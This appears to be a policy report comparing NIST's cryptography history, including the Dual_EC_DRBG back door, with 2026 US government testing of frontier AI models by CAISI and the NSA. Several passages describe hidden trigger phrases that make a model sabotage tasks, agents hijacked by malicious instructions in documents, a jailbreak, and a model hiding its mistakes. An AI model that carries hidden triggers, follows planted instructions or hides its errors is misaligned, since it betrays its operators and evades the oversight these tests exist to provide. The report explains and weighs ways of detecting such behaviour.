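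NIST accepted 15 designs, ten of them from outside the United States. Submitters had to explain their designs at a conference in August 1998, where other cryptographers suggested attacks on the spot. By the second conference, in March 1999, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15. NIST asked the audience which designs should be finalists. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 77 votes in favour and one against. Deutsche Telekom's design got one in favour and 84 against. The votes were unofficial, but the five designs with the most support became NIST's finalists.

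Researchers also compared the designs' safety margins. These ciphers scramble a message in repeated rounds, and attackers usually start with versions that have fewer rounds. If a cipher has 16 rounds, its users have much more protection against future discoveries when the best attack breaks a six-round version than when it breaks a 15-round version. NIST chose Rijndael and announced the finished standard in December 2001.

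The NSA took part without controlling the result. It did not object to the competition or submit a design, so NIST did not have to judge an NSA entry. NIST published the NSA's report on how well the finalists ran in hardware. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer who wrote another of the 2014 reports, noted that AES had since become a worldwide standard and that governments also used it to protect classified data. A civilian agency's open process had therefore solved a problem for the defence side too.

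However, open competitions are slow and expensive. The AES competition took five years, and its entrants worked unpaid on an important problem that many experts already wanted to solve. Preneel recommended more competitions but accepted that NIST could not run one for every standard.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys, no matter how strong the cipher is. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of generating such numbers, including one from the NSA called Dual_EC_DRBG.

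This method uses two fixed public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working out the number from the result is impractical. At each step, the generator multiplies both points by a secret internal number, s. It takes its output from sQ and its next internal number from sP.

Suppose the person who chose the points knows a secret number d such that P = dQ. That person can use the output to reconstruct sQ and multiply it by d:

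d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the next internal number, and with it all the later outputs. Anyone who does not know d sees only two ordinary points.

The generator hides a little of sQ. Its smallest version discards 16 of 256 bits, so an attacker who knows d has to try up to 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Researchers showed in 2006 that the output was also slightly biased. Discarding more bits would have fixed the bias and made the back door impractical to use. If the generator had discarded half the bits, the attacker would have had to try up to 2¹²⁸ possibilities. According to Felten, NIST left the bias in place at the NSA's urging.

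NIST had plenty of warning. In 2004 its staff asked a company, Cygnacom, where the points came from, and Cygnacom replied that the NSA had said not to discuss the matter. By 2005, members of the financial industry committee developing a parallel standard knew that a back door was possible. Two researchers described the problem publicly in 2007. After a magazine column discussed it, NIST responded that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number.

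The standard let developers generate their own points but advised them to use the NSA's, and developers had to include the NSA's points to get NIST's certification. NIST issued 73 validation certificates for products with Dual_EC_DRBG between July 2008 and March 2014, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2014), a cryptographer's site that is highly critical of NIST. Many of those products may never have used the method by default, though some versions of a widely known software library from the company RSA did.

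In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents from Edward Snowden that described an NSA programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014, it removed the method from its draft standard.

The reviewers did not agree on whether the NSA had planted a back door. Felten thought it highly likely. Lipner saw many failures of procedure but no clear signs of a deliberate attempt to undermine the algorithm. Preneel called NIST negligent but said he had too little information to decide whether it had been complicit. NIST made a mistake either way. Its staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether they thought the algorithm had a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

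NIST could easily have removed the doubt by choosing new points through a public procedure that anyone could check. The 1987 law also allowed it to reject the NSA's advice. But at the time NIST had no experts in elliptic curves on its staff to judge that advice, and its cryptographers were busy with the other methods in the standard.

### What the 2014 review told NIST to change

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, drawing on individual reports from seven outside experts, told NIST to hire more cryptographers, bring in outside reviewers, document its decisions openly and use competitions where appropriate. The committee said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but had to be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted". It also wanted NIST's leaders to seek changes to the legal requirement to consult the NSA wherever that requirement hindered independent work.

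Some experts went further. Preneel wanted a public record of every NSA comment on a standard. Ideally, he wanted NIST to have no duty to coordinate with the NSA. Lipner wanted NIST to take conflicts to the White House. But Ellen Richey of Visa advised against appealing to higher levels of government unless everyone involved shared NIST's commitment to technical merit and impartiality.

No one from the NSA attended the review's main meeting, and the NSA was still deciding which of its communications with NIST the experts could see. The experts relied heavily on NIST's account, which they found frank.

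NIST (2015) reported that it had changed its processes and investments in response. It later set up a board to choose older standards for review, and *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha and Dworkin, 2021) was the first review under the new process. But regular reviews do not guarantee timely change. NIST had reviewed DES about every five years, according to Smid, and in 1993 it reaffirmed it for another five years.

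### What carries over to AI?

The NSA's two jobs also conflict over AI, which matters more now that the agency is taking a larger role in testing frontier models. Suppose its testers find a hidden instruction that takes control of a popular model. Telling the developer would protect American banks and hospitals, but it would also stop the NSA from using the flaw to spy on foreign ministries that use the model. The NSA is more likely to keep quiet about a flaw it finds than to plant one, because it does not build these models and so has less chance to plant a flaw than it had with Dual_EC_DRBG.

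Foreign customers may distrust the NSA even if it behaves perfectly. Suspicion alone damaged the Clipper chip and NIST's reputation, so a civilian tester needs enough expertise to check the NSA's advice and must be open enough for others to check its work. It may find this expertise more easily than NIST did in 2006, because most of the leading AI specialists work for companies and universities. But the companies have their own conflicts of interest, and only the intelligence agencies are likely to know much about foreign attackers' plans.

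The comparison with encryption is weakest on publication. AES fits in a short document that anyone can study. A frontier model has billions of parameters, which its developer usually keeps secret. Some companies publish theirs, which lets outsiders attack the model freely, but outsiders still cannot work out its behaviour by reading the parameters. Most evaluations of closed models are more like the Skipjack review, in which a few chosen experts examined something that everyone else had to take on trust. As with Clipper, the experts could be right about the model and miss a flaw in the system around it.

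NIST should have asked whether Dual_EC_DRBG might contain a back door, but the same test is too strict for AI. NIST could drop a suspect method because it had three others. Any current language model might contain hidden behaviour, and Anthropic's experiments with trigger phrases showed that standard safety tests can miss it. Officials who ruled out every such model would have none left, so they have to decide how much damage hidden behaviour could do in a given task and limit the model's access accordingly.

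Cryptographers also have a fairly clear idea of failure. They consider a cipher flawed if someone finds a much faster way to break it than trying every key. Bad advice from a planning tool has no such definition. A five-year competition would also be too slow for approving a model that its developer will replace within months. A competition to find better test methods makes more sense, since a good method can outlast the models it tests. The organisers could publish the methods and scoring rules, but would have to keep some test questions secret from developers.

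During the AES competition, NIST worried that the NSA might find a classified weakness in one of the designs. NIST would then have had to reject the design without explaining why. Smid says the two agencies discussed this and found no good solution, but the problem never arose. The problem is more likely to arise with AI, because military testers will routinely use secret scenarios. For encryption, Lipner advised that NIST could consider a classified evaluation but should also publish an unclassified one with consistent results. That would work for an AI model if civilian testers could reproduce the failure found in the secret test with harmless material, such as a hidden instruction in a loan application instead of a captured document. If the failure appeared only in the secret scenario, the public would again have to trust the agency.

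## Who tests frontier models for the US government, and why has that changed?

For encryption, NIST sets the standards and the NSA advises it. In June 2026, President Trump came close to reversing those roles for frontier models. The NSA's director now decides which models are good enough at hacking to need special handling, while NIST is one of several offices the testers must consult. NIST's testing unit, CAISI, still tests models but has little say in what happens next, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its results.

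### The 2024 arrangement

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed in October 2024, gave the civilian side the lead. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the memorandum's priorities as safety, security and talent. NSM-25 made the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, the main contact for companies willing to let the government test their models before or after release. A company could deal with one civilian office instead of negotiating separately with an intelligence agency, a nuclear weapons laboratory and a medical research institute.

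The institute was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, if the developers agreed. Its testers would examine whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. They would also check whether it behaved maliciously without human direction and whether it could automate the building of other dangerous models.

Specialist agencies took on the tests that depend most on secrets. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, was to develop fast classified tests of cyber threats. The Department of Energy, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, was to do the same for nuclear and radiological threats. A tester who asks a model for help with a nuclear weapon has to know whether the answer would work, and few people outside the weapons laboratories can judge that. Publishing the correct answers would also cause much of the harm the testers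 want to prevent.

In November 2024 the institute brought these agencies together in the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chaired. The other members came from the Department of Defense (including the NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They were to share expertise and equipment, and to develop tests and carry out assessments together. In principle, a company could give the institute early access to a model, and the institute could then have nuclear scientists, biologists and the NSA's hackers examine it.

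This division sensibly assigned work according to each agency's expertise. But it left a small civilian office to coordinate departments with far more money and staff, and it worked only if companies chose to take part.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. They included no provision for informing the public about the tests.

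The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign models. CAISI remained the main contact for industry. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies with agreements to five, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

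By then CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), an article on a minor news site. The article describes all of them as published, which is doubtful because the early agreements did not require publication and CAISI tested some models before their release. Much of what CAISI learned probably stayed with the companies and other agencies.

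CAISI's published findings could be useful to civilians. In its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. That would matter to a bank choosing a model for an assistant that reads loan applications.

CAISI was less secure inside the government than its agreements might suggest. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website describing the three new agreements.

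### What Executive Order 14409 assigns

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and it cannot give them powers over companies that Congress has not granted. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is dated 2 June 2026. It creates a category called the "covered frontier model", based on how capable a model is at cyber operations, and divides the work as follows.

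| Job | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Build the classified cyber benchmark and design the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security |
| Advise on both | The National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, both in the White House, and NIST |
| Determine what counts as a covered model | The NSA's director, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials |
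| Submit models | Developers, if they wish |

Two of the three agencies that build the benchmark are civilian, so the order does not put testing entirely under the armed forces. But the NSA's director makes the decision. The director does not have to consult NIST about it, and the order does not mention CAISI.

The order's wording doesn't make entirely clear what the NSA's director decides. It directs the agencies to determine a threshold and to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", then in the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director. This could mean setting the threshold, applying it to each model, or both. In a letter about the order, Senator Ted Budd took the director's role to include deciding when to share the assessments.

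The government has not revealed how the benchmark works, but any threshold has a margin of error. Suppose the benchmark consists of 50 independent hacking tasks, and a model is covered if it completes at least 30. A model that succeeds at such tasks half the time would complete 25 on average, but would reach 30 by chance in about one test in ten. With 500 tasks and a threshold of 300, this would almost never happen. The score would also depend on how much time and which tools the testers gave the model. Outside experts, who could normally examine such choices, can't see them here.

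A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example. Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners are due to get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Press accounts often describe this instead as a 30-day review before public release.

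The order also bars officials from treating this part of it as authority for compulsory licensing. If a major developer declined to take part, the government could therefore have no early test of its models. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a possible gap, and also notes that the order provides no new money and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for the benchmark.

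Other parts of the order would help civilians directly. The Treasury is to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Department of Homeland Security is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A bank could then benefit from the NSA's knowledge of a flaw without seeing the secret information behind it, if the NSA was willing to report the flaw.

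### What NSPM-11 adds

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance. While the earlier order concerns models before release, NSPM-11 covers the AI that defence, intelligence and other national security agencies use, including the contract terms on which they buy it. The secretary of commerce is not among its 15 addressees.

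The memorandum gave the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director, acting for the secretary of defense, 120 days to submit standard TEVV methods to the science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review. The deadline was 3 October, and it is unclear whether the agencies met it. The methods must cover checking that high-security systems meet requirements and keeping those systems reliable after installation. The reviewers are to publish the methods "where appropriate", so civilian testers may see some of them.

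The Department of Defense could end up with two sets of test procedures, one from the NSA and one from the team that Congress told to write an assessment framework by June 2027, unless somebody reconciles them.

NSPM-11 also orders a plan for an AI test range for national security uses. The range is one item in a roadmap for advanced computing that White House officials must deliver within 90 days. It depends on funding from Congress. The memorandum does not describe what the range would contain or whether universities and companies could use it.

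Some provisions could help with shared safety problems. Agencies are to prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Steerability" means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, which comes close to alignment. The policy for AI in national security systems is to match the civilian government's rules as far as appropriate. The NSA's AI Security Center and its partner agencies are to work with willing companies on threats to their models, joint attack exercises and security research that the companies could not do alone.

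Neither the order nor the memorandum mentions TRAINS, and it is unclear whether the taskforce still meets. Agencies such as the Department of Energy can still test models for nuclear dangers under their own legal authority. But with NSM-25 gone, they have no published presidential instruction to do so through a civilian contact.

### The pause in CAISI's reports

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo described the background as a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. The Standing named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials behind the instruction.

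A short pause in publishing some results would have been reasonable. A public CAISI score for hacking could have helped outsiders guess a secret threshold, and a public verdict that differed from the NSA's would have confused developers. These reasons do not apply to a report that a Chinese model is easy to hijack, or to a description of a test method. It is unclear whether the pause ended after the framework was finished in August.

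Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In the letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he praises the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and accepts that attackers could steal models, poison their data or inject malicious prompts. But he also calls CAISI a trusted resource for leading AI companies and says its reports help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the other agencies and publish "to the extent possible".

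The letter shows that open testing had support beyond the administration's critics, but it doesn't propose a rule for deciding which findings are too dangerous to publish.

### The models held back in June

On 12 June, ten days after an order that disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July.

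Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, was apparently one trigger. The government had not agreed with developers on a threshold for when a model was too dangerous to release, and the decision was not based on a formal testing process.

The legal basis was also uncertain. US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review's blog on executive power objects that a foreign user of a model has only potential access to outputs that do not exist yet, which the Commerce Department's export bureau has said does not count as a release. The department could in principle have put the model on its control list, but the category that would have covered model weights (the trained parameters) came from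 a Biden-era rule that the bureau rescinded in May 2025.

CAISI played a small part, although it belongs to the department that made the decision. Transformer reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was briefed on the model's capabilities, and that his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. The outcome depended more on a struggle among people close to the president, including the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary. Even parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5.

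OpenAI met similar pressure two weeks later. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). General release followed in July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the two cases proved a programme described as voluntary had become involuntary licensing.

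That fairly describes how the companies were treated in June, though the legal position is less clear. The order does not compel developers to submit models, but developers now know that the government may use another law against a model it dislikes, so refusing to cooperate looks risky. It is hard to tell from two cases whether this will become routine, and both came before the agencies had finished the framework.

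### CAISI after June

Fall resigned in July after three months as director. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would lead CAISI for the time being. Raman, previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, had just taken over NIST, which announced his confirmation on 6 July (NIST (2026)). He became CAISI's third leader in about four months, while also running the rest of NIST.

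*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that on 27 July NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. The launch suggests that NIST's wider work on AI measurement continued despite the dispute over CAISI, although grading how well a model performs is different from finding out what harm it could do.

In mid-July Transformer reported that CAISI would play a "crucial" role in the new voluntary standards. The version of the framework that officials showed companies on 4 August put no single agency in charge. Various administration officials would take part in the reviews, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

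### The NSA wants "all the models"

On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* points out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy inside a government network, or receive a model for security testing. Kosiba did not name the companies or say whether any had handed over an unreleased model.

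These arrangements raise different concerns because the NSA uses models as well as testing them. The New York Times, cited by Defense One, reported that the agency has been trying out Anthropic's Mythos on the defences of US military networks and assessing how well it can find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A model that scored high on hacking would worry officials who protect hospitals, but the NSA's intelligence staff would find it more attractive.

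Early access could therefore give the agency a new hacking tool up to 30 days before anyone outside the government and the developer has it. The order subjects this access to requirements on confidentiality and use, so the framework may forbid spying with a model submitted for testing. Outsiders cannot check, because the government has not published the framework.

### What the government refuses to disclose

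Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to Axios, a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either criterion. During the review, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which of its employees can use it and log who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

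The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A practical reason is that nobody can recall such a model or control who uses it after release. But the framework therefore misses some of the models that attackers can most easily adapt. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported in August that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

The companies at the 4 August meeting included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Other firms did not learn the terms. People in the industry told Semafor that these firms might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about, which would weaken a voluntary system.

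An administration official told The Next Web in August that the benchmark and the threshold were classified but the framework was not. Even so, the White House did not intend to publish the framework. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme worked. His distinction seems right for most of the rules. If the benchmark's tasks were public, developers could train a model to fail them and escape review, and attackers could learn which techniques worry the NSA. An enemy would probably gain little from knowing how long a review lasts or how a company can challenge the result.

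Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued two White House offices, the Treasury and the Commerce Department on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), also signed by the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that secrecy would probably reduce public trust in the government.

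The government replied on 30 October that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the letter and its list of 30 records, totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page May draft of an executive order, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

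The messages on the list run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving early users more than a month before they finished the framework. The first message came the day before OpenAI confirmed the limited release of GPT-5.6. The government says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which suggests that companies proposed many of the names.

The government withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption, claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage". That exemption protects only properly classified information, yet in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified all or part of the document later, or the official may have been speaking loosely.

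The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and says it came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed in early November, and as far as is publicly known, there was still none in early December. The public does not know the benchmark, the threshold, the framework's terms or the trusted partners' names, and the government has not confirmed which companies take part.

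### The case for each agency

The best argument for testing by the NSA is that it knows what attackers can already do. Suppose a civilian tester finds that a new model can break into 30 out of 50 practice networks. The result is alarming if no foreign intelligence service could do as well without the model, but less so if several already have better tools. The NSA is far more likely than the civilian tester to know which is true, and how closely the practice networks resemble real ones. It can also compare the model's methods with attacks it has seen, including many it could not describe to CAISI staff who lack security clearances.

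It also has more experience than most civilian offices in protecting secrets, which matters to a company handing over an unreleased model. But the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

CAISI's advantages are its relationships with companies, its published methods and its wider remit. Developers had been giving it models for almost two years before the order. According to Transformer, CAISI's technical staff are widely considered among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI. CAISI can publicly compare American and Chinese models, and it does not share the NSA's conflict of interest over flaws.

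CAISI is short of money and authority. It has about $15 million this year: $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan. Evaluating one advanced model thoroughly can cost millions, so many of its more than 40 evaluations were probably fairly narrow. Transformer also notes that in their published accounts of GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit Britain's AI Security Institute with finding several vulnerabilities but don't credit CAISI with any. CAISI may have reported some privately. No one in the government or the companies is legally required to act on its findings.

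The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. Removing a director after four days might then do less damage, because the office's duties would depend less on the White House. The bill would not make companies submit their models. Another draft bill would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license independent auditors. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes a related case for verifiable evidence.

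The NSA's strengths are a reason to give it the classified cyber test, as NSM-25 had already done. They are a weaker reason to leave NIST out of the decision on covered models, and little reason to stop CAISI's reports on other subjects. An official could accept the NSA's judgment on whether a model is dangerously good at hacking and still want CAISI to tell hospitals whether the model is easy to hijack.

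### What a cyber benchmark leaves out

The order's benchmark measures how well a model can attack other computers, not how easily someone can attack the model. A model that is poor at hacking could still follow an instruction hidden in a loan application, much as the DeepSeek agents were prone to follow malicious instructions, and its hacking score would not reveal this vulnerability.

The benchmark also leaves out most of the other dangers on the 2024 list, including help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The leaked definition of a covered model refers to national security risks in general, so the agencies may be looking at some of these. But the order itself covers a model only on the basis of its cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but unusually good at designing biological viruses could fall below the threshold and reach the public without a review under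 the framework.

The two documents treat alignment differently. NSPM-11 requires AI adopted by national security agencies to be steerable and controllable, but the order sets no such test for models that companies sell to everyone else. A high hacking score would show that a model could do great damage, but not whether it was likely to do so against its operators' wishes. Neither document sets a test for unequal error rates or automation bias.

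The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. The AI Now Institute similarly criticized the leaked framework, saying it does not seem to address many core concerns about AI safety.

Starting with hacking is defensible because testers can often tell whether a model broke into a computer, but have no comparable measure of whether its values are sound. The danger was also immediate. Anthropic had withheld the first version of Mythos from the public because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. A 30-day review that tried to cover every kind of failure would probably cover none of them well.

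That defence depends on someone else testing for the rest. CAISI can do so under its agreements with the five companies, and its staff were still testing models in July. But if its reports remain on hold, a hospital deciding whether to buy a new model will have to rely on the developer's account and whatever outside testers publish.

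## What should companies and universities do, and on what terms?

Hospitals and armed forces that rely on a developer's account of a new model are relying on the people who know the model best and have the most to lose from bad news about it. They still need the developer, because some of the evidence about a model exists only inside the company that trained it.

### What only the developer can supply

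Testers who suspect that a model has already seen their questions can write new ones and compare its scores, but only the developer can search the training data. Developers also save copies of a model during training. If the finished model has a fault, such as hiding its mistakes, engineers can test the earlier copies to find out when it began, then look at what they were training the model to do at the time.

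Access to a model's internals matters most for finding hidden behaviour. Suppose a three-word phrase, drawn from 50,000 possible words, triggers sabotage. An outsider who can only send messages and read the replies would have 1.25 × 10¹⁴ phrases to try, which would take almost 4,000 years at 1,000 phrases a second. Engineers who can examine the model's parameters and internal calculations do not have to guess the phrase, though they may still miss the sabotage.

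Deep repairs to a model also require its developer. A customer can block certain requests or limit what the model can reach. But according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot update its model Claude like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The agency could see the refusals but needed Anthropic's help to fix them.

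### Why its own tests are not enough

A developer pays for only part of the harm its model does. Suppose delaying a release by a month would cost a developer $100 million, and the extra testing would catch a flaw with a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, so society would gain from the delay. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost sales, its own expected loss is $20 million, so it does better by releasing on time. This incentive can affect how hard even honest managers look for flaws.

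A company can also overrate a model by accident. Suppose it trains ten versions that would each fail 10 per cent of tasks in the long run, tries each on 100 randomly chosen tasks, and releases the one with the fewest failures. On average, that version will have failed fewer than six tasks. If somebody else gave it 100 new tasks, it would probably fail about ten.

After release, the developer may see very little of what happens on a military network. Anthropic cannot read the Department of Defense's prompts to Claude. A monitor on the military version gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores either.

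Before a new Claude model goes into use, the Department and the cloud companies that host it test its security and evaluate its behaviour with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the evaluation. This is a sensible way to divide the work. The court based this account on a statement from Anthropic that the government did not dispute, and the account includes little detail about how demanding the tests were.

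### The two uses that Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Department allowed some uses that its commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department had accepted those limits for some time, and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

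In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's portal for generative AI. The Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He said Anthropic had based the proposed limits on its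 knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions. The district court later pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

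Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave the Department up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later, and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Two civilian agencies, the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, stopped using Claude within about a week, although the dispute was over military work and surveillance.

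The Department's fullest explanation is a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or back doors. He also objected that Anthropic wanted limits stricter than the law, had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and was becoming hostile in the press.

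In a later statement to the court, Michael said that the "approval role" referred to a meeting in December 2025, where Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If an officer had to phone a supplier during an attack, that would be a serious objection, even if the limits were sound. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "I think we are very close here."

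### Two courts, opposite results

The Department had relied on two laws, so two courts heard the dispute. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had failed to follow the law on supply-chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system.

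The judge based much of the ruling on technical facts. Once Claude is running on the Department's systems, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, and the model does not change by itself. The Department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, then argued mainly that it did not trust Anthropic. The judge accepted that the Department could choose its suppliers, but not that it could penalise Anthropic so broadly. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

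The other case went straight to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, which declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes how the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of courts managing the Department's access to AI during a war. On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic.

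The law in this case defines supply-chain risk partly as conduct that could "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile conduct, such as spying by a foreign state. The majority held that motive did not matter and that it was enough that the company might restrict how the system worked, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that Congress had been worried about deliberate and deceptive subversion. She wrote that the majority's reading would treat a contractor as a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the Department finds unreasonable.

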